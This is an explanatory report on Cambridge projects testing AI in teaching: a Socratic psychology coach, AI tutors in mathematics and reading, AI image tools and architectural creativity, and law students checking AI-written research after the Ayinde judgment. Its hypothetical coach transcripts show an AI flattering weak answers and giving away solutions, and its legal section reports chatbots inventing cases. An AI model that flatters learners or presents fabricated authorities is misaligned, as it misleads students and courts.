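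The coach asks Priya, a first-year student, what the researchers compared. She writes that one group had music and the other didn't. It asks whether anything else differed, and she can't think of anything. The coach suggests that she reread the paragraph on recruitment and describe a typical member of each group. "The music people came at four," she writes, "so maybe they were just tired." The coach asks how she would change the study, and she suggests running both groups at four. It then asks who would decide which group each student joined. Priya realises that students who choose to work with music may differ from those who choose silence, so the researchers should assign them at random. The coach asks what the original results support. She answers that the students who had music in the afternoon remembered fewer words, but nobody can tell why.

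Priya found the problem herself after one hint about where to look. In a worse version of the conversation, she again can't think of another difference, and the coach replies that the music group came in the afternoon, so tiredness is a possible confound. It asks if that makes sense, then if random assignment would help, and she says yes both times. She now knows what is wrong with this paper, but she hasn't practised finding the flaw, and next week's paper will have a different one.

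The coach can also accept a weak answer. Suppose Priya says that the sample was small, and the coach praises her critical thinking and moves on to the statistics. Forty students is a small sample, but four hundred students on the same timetable would have had the same confound. Priya has learned to make a criticism that applies to many psychology papers and doesn't require reading them.

Both bad conversations are friendly and fluent, so a student might rate them highly. The team could catch them by testing the coach with weak answers before any student uses it, and later by reading a sample of transcripts to see whether the student or the coach named the flaw first. Counting the coach's questions would not be enough, because a question like "could the afternoon group have been tired?" gives the answer away.

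### Testing students on a new paper

Both groups need to judge a paper they have never seen, alone and without AI, some time after the practice ends, because a good transcript can't show what a student will do without the coach. The paper should have a different flaw from the ones they practised on, or the test will partly measure memory. It would also help to include a sound study, because students who have spent weeks looking for flaws may start to condemn everything they read, and a test with only bad papers would reward them for it.

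The delay matters because people forget. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 American undergraduates on a technical topic straight after they had studied it and again about a week later. Students allowed to use AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. A trial with only the first test would have measured only the larger lead, though this study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the drop.

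The markers should not know which group a student was in, because a marker who hopes the coach works may judge its users' answers more generously. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues trained three doctoral students to mark answers with a detailed scoring scheme and kept them unaware of how each pupil had studied. To check their consistency, all three marked answers from the same 35 pupils, and their scores agreed almost perfectly. Markers would probably agree less often about how well a student had criticised an unfamiliar paper, so the Cambridge team may need two markers for every answer.

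### Trials in mathematics and physics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, is the best-known warning about AI tutors. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with no AI, and some with a version with guardrails, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld full solutions.

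KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. Pupils with the guarded version solved 127% more and then did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. The guardrails prevented the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this is not evidence that they produced a gain. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, so the Cambridge team can't rely on asking students whether the coach helped.

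*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more encouraging result from a trial with 194 students on an undergraduate physics course at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in class, where students solved problems together and got feedback from experienced teachers. The students learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time. The abstract of the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported that they learned more than twice as much.

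KQED reports that Kestin gave the Harvard tutor the same activities and feedback notes that he planned to use in class, and that it was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before revealing the answer. Students were tested immediately after each lesson, so the results are weak evidence of how much they remembered later. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course engagement doubled* (2024), the researchers recommend using such tutors to introduce difficult material, which would free class time for more advanced skills. Judging a research paper is arguably one of those skills.

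Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the largest of the 2026 trials, which enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs, and teachers introduced each session and led a discussion afterwards. These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

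Guided Learning behaved much as a Socratic coach should. 76% of its messages contained guiding questions, and only 2% gave direct solutions. But Google was testing its own product. The control classes also continued with ordinary lessons, so the gain may be partly due to the tablets, the work in pairs or the way teachers structured the sessions. Pupils who were already strong in mathematics gained more. A coach at Cambridge might also help stronger students more, although they need less help.

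### Reading with a chatbot

Reading is rather different from solving mathematics problems, which have right answers. The trial by Kreijkes and colleagues at Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research is more relevant here. Pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools studied two history passages. Every pupil used a chatbot for one passage. For the other, some took notes on their own and others took notes while using the chatbot. The chatbot could define words, explain ideas and summarise key points. Three days later the pupils sat a test, and the researchers analysed results from 344 of them.

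| Average score three days later | Comprehension (out of 12) | Recall of facts (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| First group: chatbot only | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| First group: notes only | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| Second group: chatbot only | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Second group: chatbot and notes | 4.1 | 9.7 |

Both kinds of note-taking worked better than the chatbot alone, but most pupils preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it had helped them more. No group read the passage without either notes or the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using the chatbot was worse than just reading. It suggests that students should write something of their own while they read, and both the coach and a worksheet would require this.

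*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises further evidence from three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026). AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading while they had it, but they then persisted less and did worse on tasks without it. Contractor and Reyes report that people who had asked for hints did better on the later problems than people who had asked for answers. This is only a correlation, and more motivated people may be more likely to ask for hints.

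Contractor and Reyes's own trial is more favourable to AI, and its students are closer in age to Weatherhead's. The students had 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and about half could use ordinary ChatGPT. A week later, those who had been allowed AI scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on an unaided test and 0.24 higher on an unaided essay, though neither result quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who let AI write for them handed in much better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later. This pattern is only suggestive, because they were just 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

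Contractor and Reyes also describe an experiment in Berlin by Fischer and colleagues (2025), in which 334 university students studied two excerpts from an economics textbook. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those who had only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor scored only 0.13 higher, a difference that could have been chance. I would have expected this second group to do better, since they had to struggle with the text first.

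The shorter time with the tutor may explain the difference, but the result gives some reason to doubt that help should always come late.

### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 trials that compared AI with no AI on unaided tests, leaving out their own, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). Results vary widely between studies. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of AI in mathematics learning, includes one study of 86 pupils with an effect of −0.40 and another of 60 pupils with an effect of 1.62. Small studies produce extreme results partly by chance, but results also differ among the larger trials, for reasons that matter to the Cambridge team.

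One reason is that AI replaced different things. In Turkey, the plain chatbot replaced some of the pupils' own practice. At Harvard, the tutor replaced a class and let students work at their own pace. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, AI replaced part of an ordinary lesson. Cambridge students already discuss their reading with a supervisor, so a coach may have less to add.

What students do with the AI matters too. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor, for example by withholding answers or providing a structured set of prompts. Later test scores rose in four of the six. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone 35 minutes, but in trials where students can stop whenever they like, AI may reduce their learning simply because they finish sooner.

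The tests also differ. In these trials, students mostly had to solve problems like the ones they had practised, or remember and explain material they had studied. Weatherhead's students will have to find the weaknesses in a paper on a new subject, which requires them to apply a way of thinking they learned from other papers. A coach that helps students with the first kind of test might not help them with the second.

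### The case for worksheets

A well-made worksheet may work just as well. Students can ask much the same questions about most psychology studies: who took part, how the researchers put them into groups, what they measured and what else could explain the result. A teacher can print these questions with a model answer for each paper and check every word beforehand. Students who use the worksheet won't see invented flaws or get praise for weak answers, and it costs almost nothing to run.

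Research on earlier tutoring software gives this view some support. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* found four studies, all in high school physics, that compared an adaptive tutor with a non-adaptive one. Only one found a significant advantage for the adaptive tutor. In one of the other three, both groups used the same program for a single class period. For one group, it broke every step into smaller ones. For the other, it did so only where pupils' prior knowledge suggested they needed it. With groups of 37 and 35 pupils, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

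The Cambridge trial could also miss a small advantage for the coach. If the coach's advantage over a worksheet were 0.15 standard deviations, as in the Taipei trial, a simple comparison would need about 700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Similar results from two much smaller groups would therefore not show that the coach and the worksheet work equally well, although a department might still reasonably choose the cheaper option.

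The best argument for the coach is that students often don't know when their answer is weak. Priya could write "small sample" on a worksheet, read a model answer about the time of day and think she had more or less got it. A coach that works properly would make her try again. But if many students give the same weak answer, a teacher can see this in the transcripts and add a line to the worksheet: "If you wrote that the sample was small, would a larger one have fixed the problem?"

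## Testing whether AI makes architecture students more creative

Michal Gath-Morad's team is studying how AI affects architecture students' creativity. A design can be good in many ways, so the team has no single right answer to check students' work against. This makes creativity harder to assess than whether a psychology student has found the flaw in a paper.

ai@cam says students will complete comparable design tasks with and without AI. Some tasks will cover early layouts. Others will cover rendering, which means making realistic pictures of a building whose form the student has already developed. Independent experts will then judge the originality, variety and suitability of the work.

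Gath-Morad trained as both an architect and a cognitive scientist, and she teaches second-year courses on professional skills and human-centred design, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Michal Gath-Morad*. The study will take place within Cambridge teaching, follow students over time and use AI tools that her research group has developed, according to a notice from the group (University of Cambridge, 2026). Using its own tools should make it easier for the team to control what students see, but the results may not carry over to the image generators that students use at home.

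### Layouts and renderings

At the layout stage, a student decides where people enter, which rooms sit next to each other and where the light comes from. An AI image can suggest an arrangement the student had not considered, but it can also lead the student to stop looking for alternatives too early because it looks finished. For example, a student who sees a polished image of a library at dusk may adopt the design before noticing that the reading room faces a car park.

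Students have usually settled the main idea by the rendering stage, so AI has less scope to improve or spoil it and mostly affects materials, light and atmosphere. The risk at this stage is probably that renderings will look alike, with the same pale timber and evening haze on buildings that have quite different plans. AI could therefore help at one stage and harm at the other, and an average across both would hide this.

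Kapsalis (2026), in *Gen-AI-tecture*, summarises a 2025 study in which architecture and interior architecture students were enthusiastic about image generators early in the design process but less willing to accept them later, when they thought originality and critical judgement mattered most. Caution may matter more early on, since the early images can shape the whole building.

### Getting stuck on an example

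Design fixation means staying close to the first or most familiar solution when better or more varied ones exist. Researchers often measure it by showing people an example and counting how many of its features they repeat. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 60 people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. The example in their brief was a cute robot with 14 countable features. One third worked unaided, one third could use Google's image search, and one third could use the image generator Midjourney.

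According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about three of the example robot's features when people worked unaided and about five when they had AI. Sketches made with image search repeated nearly as many as those made with AI. The prompts participants typed help to explain the effect of AI. Of the 117 prompts, 44% contained a word from the brief and 57% contained "robot" or "chatbot". Of the images Midjourney produced in response, 44% were humanoid robots much like the example.

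One participant did move away from the example robot by typing "goddess", but then drew three similar women's faces, all close to Midjourney's images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement, because the designer's fixation shifts from the original example to the AI's images. Their fixation score didn't detect it, since a woman's face shares few features with a robot. The Cambridge team could detect such cases by saving the images each student saw and comparing the final designs with them.

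The experiment used a 2023 version of Midjourney, which had a tiny effect on originality (0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1). Other results conflict with this finding, and *Inkspire* (2025) describes the evidence on AI and fixation as contradictory.

### Making the comparison fair

Suppose every student designs a library without AI in November and a small museum with AI in February. If the museums are better, the reason could be AI, the three extra months of teaching, or that a museum is an easier building to make striking.

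The usual remedy is counterbalancing. Half the class uses AI for the first task and the other half uses it for the second, so improvement over time and differences between the briefs affect both conditions equally. Each student's work with AI can also be compared with their own work without it, which matters when some students draw much better than others.

The closest precedent for the Cambridge project is *Prompting Design* (Huff, George and Fernberg, 2026), in which 35 third-year landscape architecture students in Utah each designed two residential gardens, one with Midjourney as a source of ideas and one without. The second brief kept the plot and house the same size but changed the layout of the house, so that students couldn't hand in the same garden twice. Three licensed landscape architects scored the 70 designs from 1 to 5.

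| Average score | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| Functionality | 2.87 | 2.82 |
| Variety of forms and materials | 2.58 | 2.55 |
| Overall quality | 2.52 | 2.63 |

Huff and colleagues report the gain in originality as statistically significant, but they tested only for an increase. Their 95% interval for the effect includes zero, and testing for a change in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.09. The other differences could easily be due to chance. Students who said AI had helped them most to explore new ideas tended to get lower marks for function and balance.

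Counterbalancing doesn't remove every effect of order. Students who use AI first may carry its ideas into the unaided task, which can't happen to students who work unaided first. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's work stayed more alike even after they lost access to AI. If this happens at Cambridge, the unaided designs will look more like the AI-assisted ones and the measured effect will be too small. Comparing only the first task from each half of the class would avoid the problem but discard half the data. Because the Cambridge study follows students over time, the researchers could also check whether students' unaided work grows more alike from one task to the next.

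The team must also decide what students may use when they don't have AI. In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI image generator with a more traditional source of ideas, ArchDaily, a website of real buildings. Thirty-six students, many without architectural training, sketched a laboratory building on their own for 30 minutes. They then revised it for another 30, half with the image generator and half with ArchDaily. The judges' scores showed no significant difference overall between the two groups.

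Architects have always looked at other people's buildings, so comparing AI with a library of precedents is more realistic than comparing it with working unaided. But the first comparison can't stand in for the second. In the avatar experiment, AI looked clearly worse than working unaided but only slightly worse than image search. The Cambridge team may also struggle to keep AI out of the unaided condition if students work at home, since Kapsalis cites a survey in which nearly 70% of architecture students already used AI independently.

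Finally, the judges, like the markers in the psychology trial, shouldn't know who used AI. Huff and colleagues hid this from their judges, who correctly identified the AI projects 49% of the time when asked to guess, which is about chance. But those students had used AI mainly for inspiration and produced the final drawings themselves. In Cambridge's rendering tasks, the AI may make the final picture, and errors such as a garbled shop sign or a staircase that leads nowhere would show the judges that AI was used.

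### Asking experts what is creative

The standard way to measure the creativity of a design is to have people who know the field judge it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the best-known version, called consensual assessment, in 1982. Experienced judges, given no definition of creativity, rate the work independently. Each sees the pieces in a different random order and compares them with each other rather than with an ideal. If their ratings agree well enough, researchers use the average as the measure. Judges also rate technical skill and visual appeal, so that researchers can check whether the creativity ratings reflect more than those qualities.

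Some panels of judges agreed much more than others. The three landscape architects in Utah reached 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, while Xiao and colleagues' eight judges, four professors and four senior students, reached only 0.16 for the first drawings and 0.21 for the revised ones. At that level, about four-fifths of the variation in the panel's average scores comes from disagreement and chance rather than from the designs. That could have hidden a real benefit or harm from AI, so we can conclude very little from the lack of a difference between AI and ArchDaily.

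Those judges had received a short explanation of the criteria but had not practised on shared examples. Gath-Morad's panel could first score a few old student projects and discuss where their scores differed. This would probably raise agreement but make the judges less independent than Amabile wanted, because the discussion may lead them to adopt one person's taste.

Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are measuring creativity. In *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, people with different levels of skill each drew the same four ideas for a toaster, and 360 reviewers ranked the ideas for creativity. An idea was more likely to rank first when it was drawn well. This is a serious problem for a study of AI, which can make a beautiful picture of an ordinary building. Eight judges could agree almost perfectly because they were all responding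 to the quality of the picture rather than the design.

For layouts, the team can deal with this by having someone redraw every design as a plain plan at the same scale. A similar check worked for written ideas in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), which found that people were keener to buy products thought up by AI than by humans. Having AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style made no meaningful difference, so smoother writing didn't explain the result. Renderings are harder to deal with because the picture is what students are supposed to produce. The judges could at least see the plain plan before the picture, and score the idea separately from the skill of the image.

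Suitability also needs its own score. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, had 36 people design social media advertisements with and without AI, in counterbalanced order. Five people from the client organisation and 155 online volunteers, none of whom knew which designs were made with AI, rated the AI-supported ones as more creative and more unconventional but no more useful. A single score for "good design" would have combined these results. The difference can matter a lot in architecture, because people may have to live for fifty years with a staircase that is original but too awkward for moving furniture.

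### One original design, six similar ones

"Variety" can refer to at least three things. Huff and colleagues' judges scored the range of forms and materials within one garden. In the avatar study, it meant the number of different kinds of idea one person sketched. It can also mean how much the designs of a whole class differ from each other, but a judge who scores designs one at a time can't measure this.

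In a hypothetical class, six students each design two small libraries to closely matched briefs, the first without AI and the second with it. Without AI, two students choose a courtyard, and the others choose a tower, a long hall, a spiral ramp and a group of pavilions. With AI, four design a sweeping timber roof and two design a terraced atrium. Judges who see the designs one at a time find the timber roofs fairly fresh, so the average originality score goes up.

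| | Designs of each type | Pairs of the same type | Average originality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 15 | 3.0 |
| With AI | 4, 2 | 7 of 15 | 3.5 |

Six designs make 15 possible pairs. Without AI, only the two courtyards match. With AI, the four timber roofs make six matching pairs and the two atriums make one more, so the chance that two randomly chosen designs share a type rises from 7% to 47%. Each student may rightly feel that AI gave them a new idea, even though it gave other students much the same idea.

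The measure depends on who sorts the designs into types and how broad they make them, from "building with a roof", which would make every pair match, to types so narrow that a difference in window size would rule out a match. In the avatar study, two people who didn't know the conditions sorted 277 sketches into 83 groups, and Gath-Morad's team could use the same method. In a small class, one student can also change the figure a lot. If one of the four timber-roof students had produced a design that matched no one else's, the number of matching pairs would have fallen from seven to four. Software could instead score how similar each pair is, as Nguyen and colleagues did with written work, but the scores may reflect the style of the pictures more than the plans of the buildings.

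Seeing the whole set at once can also change how judges score originality. A judge may give the first timber roof a 4 and the fourth a 2 after seeing three others. If the team wants separate measures of originality and variety, it should randomise the order of the designs and ask about the variety of each set only after judges have scored the designs individually.

### Better ideas, but more alike

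The pattern in the invented class also appears in real studies of writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated AI-assisted short stories as more creative than unaided ones, but the assisted stories were more similar to each other. Later experiments with essays and brainstorming had similar results.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.53), but AI users' ideas were less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations (0.40 to 1.33). The loss of diversity is much larger than the gain in creativity, but the estimate comes from only six comparisons, all involving text, in four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's. The gain in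 creativity was concentrated among the general public and was close to zero among people from universities, which is not encouraging for a project with Cambridge students.

Nguyen and colleagues show how this narrowing can happen. They asked people why the stars might be disappearing one by one from the night sky. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars. Another blamed a huge cloud, and a third blamed aliens. The AI model's answers included a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of dark matter and a living wave of dark matter. Each is a decent idea, but they are so similar that students who copied them would all have nearly the same idea. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of answer, diversity generally fell as the share of AI-assisted answers rose.

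Evidence from design studios is more limited but somewhat more favourable to AI. Kapsalis cites a 2026 study of a supervised architecture project in which students with AI performed 14% better than a control group, particularly on form and aesthetics. This result and the small gain in the Utah gardens suggest that AI need not harm individual students' work. Neither result shows how similar the designs were across the class.

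People could disagree about how much this similarity matters. Students are marked on their own buildings, and clients are unlikely to care whether a design resembles a classmate's. Similar designs may even be a good sign, for example if everyone has put the reading room on the site's only sunny side. But architecture students learn a lot from comparing answers to the same brief, and they have little to discuss if six of them design timber roofs. Graduates who all use the same few tools could also make towns more alike. I think the team should report how suitable the designs are as well as how varied, because bad designs can also make a class's work more varied.

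### Teaching students to look further

Perhaps the problem is that people use AI lazily, and students could learn to use it to explore a wider range of ideas. One participant in the avatar study did this, starting with prompts such as "dragon", moving on to an Einstein-themed robot, then dropping both for an abstract design that looked nothing like the example. Other participants using the same software kept drawing robots.

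Diversity seems to depend on who writes the final piece. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, when AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, their answers to science questions were slightly more diverse than those of people without AI, and their stories were only slightly less diverse. When people supplied the ideas and AI did the writing, diversity was lower. Using five different models and a range of invented personas instead of a single model also increased diversity in most settings. Similarly, Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling several companies' models, or giving the model different personas and design constraints, made product ideas generated by AI alone almost as diverse as people's.

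Rewarding originality also helps. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports a trial in which 400 people wrote a short pitch for a camera, half of them with AI. AI users who could earn a bonus for originality copied less of the AI's text word for word than those rewarded for quality, and their pitches differed more from each other. Their pitches were still more alike than those written without AI. A smaller trial with short stories had a similar result, but it could have been due to chance. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more from it, so practice alone probably won't teach students to search widely.

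A studio teacher could turn these findings into a fairly simple exercise. Students would sketch two layouts by hand before opening the software, then ask it for alternatives that break an assumption the sketches share, such as having a single entrance. They would draw the final layout themselves and explain which suggestions they rejected. At the University of Derby, Kapsalis gave students a less demanding version. They generated a bedroom from scratch, then edited pictures of a living room to match it or contrast with it. The students, in two small groups, reported that the tool helped them come up with ideas. Kapsalis had no comparison group or independent judges, so the study doesn't show that the students' designs were more original or more varied.

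The Cambridge team could find out by giving some students this kind of instruction and others the same tools without it, but in a small class each group would have few students. A simpler option is to let everyone use AI freely for the first AI-assisted task and teach the exercise before the next. The team couldn't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of a few more months in the studio, but it would see whether the designs had become less alike.

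## Teaching law students to check AI-generated research

Antoinette Nestor's project at Girton College, "Seeing How We Think", will develop mock law supervisions in which students examine AI-generated legal research that looks plausible but may be unreliable. Students will check the research against the original judgments and statutes, then answer questions that challenge their conclusions. Anyone can look up a legal citation, so law teachers have a record that settles whether a student is right, which the judges in the architecture project lack. Nestor's project will produce a toolkit for supervisors, and ai@cam hopes that other subjects can also use its lessons.

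First-year law students are badly placed to notice a false authority because most cases are new to them, whereas an experienced housing lawyer will be suspicious of a leading housing case she has never heard of. Some law schools respond by keeping AI out. Berkeley now bars it for most coursework, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). But Hicks also cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at American firms, said they used AI at work, so students will meet these tools in their first jobs whatever their law school decides.

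### The Ayinde judgment

The best-known English decision on the subject is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, Frederick Ayinde challenged his council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real case about whether a charity owed business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, when the Act says only that it "may".

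The barrister denied using AI to do her research. In the judges' view, either she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. She argued that the legal principles were sound anyway, and her side compared the error to a wrong label on a tin that holds the right product. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each, and the High Court referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

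In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He had done legal research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application.

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Some of these sources are free, including the National Archives' database of judgments. A tax tribunal had recently suggested that users could reduce the risk of wrong answers by telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court disagreed, saying this would not help much and the critical safeguard was to check the output.

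### Five checks, in order

It makes sense to do the quickest checks first. If a case turns out not to exist, there is no need to check whether a later court overruled it.

1. Does the case exist? The student searches for the parties' names in a database of judgments. This catches invented cases. An empty search is not quite proof, since some older judgments appear only in printed law reports.
2. Does the citation match? Modern English judgments have a reference made up of the year, the court and a serial number. The student looks up the reference and compares the name on the judgment with the name in the research. This catches a number that belongs to another case, as with *El Gendi*, and also ordinary typing errors.
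3. What did the court decide? The student reads the facts and the outcome. This catches summaries in which the wrong side wins, or in which a dissenting judge's opinion appears as the decision of the court.
4. Does the passage support the claim? The student finds the exact paragraph and reads what comes before and after it. This catches invented quotations, and genuine ones that mean something else in context.
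5. Is the decision still good law? The student looks the case up in a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it, and checks that Parliament has not changed the statute. This catches decisions that a higher court has reversed or overruled.

A student who corrects one step has to repeat the later ones. For example, a student who replaces a fake case with a real one of a similar name still has to read the judgment. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, describes a senior Crown prosecutor whose written record relied on a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*. She said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009, but the other side argued that the legal points she had drawn from *R v J* were not in *JTB* either. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory, though it made no difference to the result.

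Students also need to know what doesn't count as checking. In the American case *Mata v Avianca*, which the High Court summarised in *Ayinde*, a court ordered a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited. ChatGPT had made them up. He asked it to summarise them and filed what it wrote. In another American case, lawyers corrected the two false citations the judge had pointed out and resubmitted the document with many others still in it.

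### Real cases, wrongly described

A student can catch an invented case with a one-minute search. A real case that the AI has described wrongly is harder to catch, because the search finds it, the citation matches, and a citator may correctly show that it is still good law. According to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a quick skim may also confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. The student has to read the judgment, which can run to dozens of pages, and understand it well enough to see that the AI's description is wrong.

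As an invented example, suppose that an AI-written memo cites a real Court of Appeal decision for the rule that a landlord who waives rent by text message can never claim it later. A student finds the case, searches the judgment for "text message" and finds almost the same sentence in paragraph 31. That paragraph sets out the tenant's argument, which the court rejects in paragraph 44, so a student who stopped at paragraph 31 would wrongly conclude that the case supports the memo.

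A search for the names of the cases cited in Al-Haroun would have caught the 18 invented ones and found the other 27. Many of those 27 did not contain the quotations attributed to them, did not support the point, or had nothing to do with the application. The judicial assistant who went through the list concluded that the "vast majority of the authorities are made up or misunderstood". In an earlier tax appeal, a man who had used AI to write his arguments cited several genuine cases, but the tribunal found that none of them supported what he said.

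This kind of error may also be becoming more typical. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, which said in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. A toolkit that mainly trained students to spot invented names would prepare them for the easier part of checking research.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

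A supervisor could give students an AI-written memo that cites ten authorities. Seven are sound, one is invented, one is a real case that the memo misreports, and one is a case that a later court overruled. Suppose one student, Amira, rejects five of the ten, including all three bad ones, while another, Ben, rejects only the invented case.

Amira caught every bad authority but rejected two of the seven sound ones. Ben accepted all seven sound authorities, but also two of the three bad ones. Both judged eight of the ten correctly, so a mark out of ten would not show that they made different kinds of mistake.

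| Student | Bad authorities caught | Sound authorities rejected | Correct out of 10 | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira, who rejects five | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 8 | 86% |
| Ben, who rejects the invented case | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 8 | 67% |
| A student who rejects everything | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 3 | 50% |
| A student who accepts everything | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 7 | 50% |

The balanced score averages the share of bad authorities that the student rejected and the share of sound ones that the student accepted. A student who rejects everything or accepts everything therefore scores no more than 50%. Students could get full marks by rejecting everything if the supervisor counted only the bad authorities caught, or by accepting everything if only false alarms counted.

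False alarms do harm in practice, because a lawyer who drops a sound authority may lose an argument that the client should have won. Solicitors also have a duty to tell the court about cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome. A supervisor might still reasonably give more weight to catching bad authorities, since a judge who finds one will probably distrust the rest of the document.

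The numbers are more useful when students also give reasons. Someone who rejected five authorities at random would catch all three bad ones one time in twelve, and a student might correctly reject the overruled case only because its name sounded odd. The supervisor can ask students which check each rejected authority failed and which paragraph or later decision shows it. Ben's answers would then suggest that he only searched for the names. Amira may have rejected two older cases because she couldn't find them online, which is easy to correct.

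The supervisor then questions the student, which, like an oral check on submitted work, shows whether the student has read the case. A supervisor might ask Ben where in the judgment the court accepts the argument that the memo attributes to it. But the supervisor should question students just as hard about the sound authorities, because an opponent in court will question them about everything. If supervisors question only wrong answers, students will learn to change their minds whenever someone questions them.

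The supervisor also has to decide whether to use genuine AI output or plant errors by hand. Genuine output is realistic, but a good current model may produce a memo without errors, and the supervisor would have to check every authority to find out. Planting errors gives a reliable answer key, though the seven sound authorities still need checking. Either way, students who know that a memo contains errors will look harder than they would at work, so the supervisor could occasionally hand out one with none. The psychology team would do well to include a sound study in its test for much the same reason.

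### Sanctions and counts since Ayinde

In *Ayinde*, the judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the barrister was so junior, and warned that this was not a precedent. Later penalties have been heavier. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reports the first case about AI errors at the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears misconduct charges against solicitors in England and Wales. A foreign lawyer registered to practise there had used AI to write his defence to an earlier charge. When the regulator pointed out false quotations and citations, he used AI to write his reply, which contained more of them. The tribunal struck him off and said either the AI misuse or the criminal conviction that had first brought him before it would have been enough on its own.

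In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years. She had cited cases that do not exist and invented paragraphs in genuine judgments, and she admitted that she had not checked all the citations well enough (Scottish Legal News, *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*). A Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer's licence after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT (Mach, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*, 2026). Warnings don't always work. Scientific American reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing made-up cases and then cited another in the next sentence.

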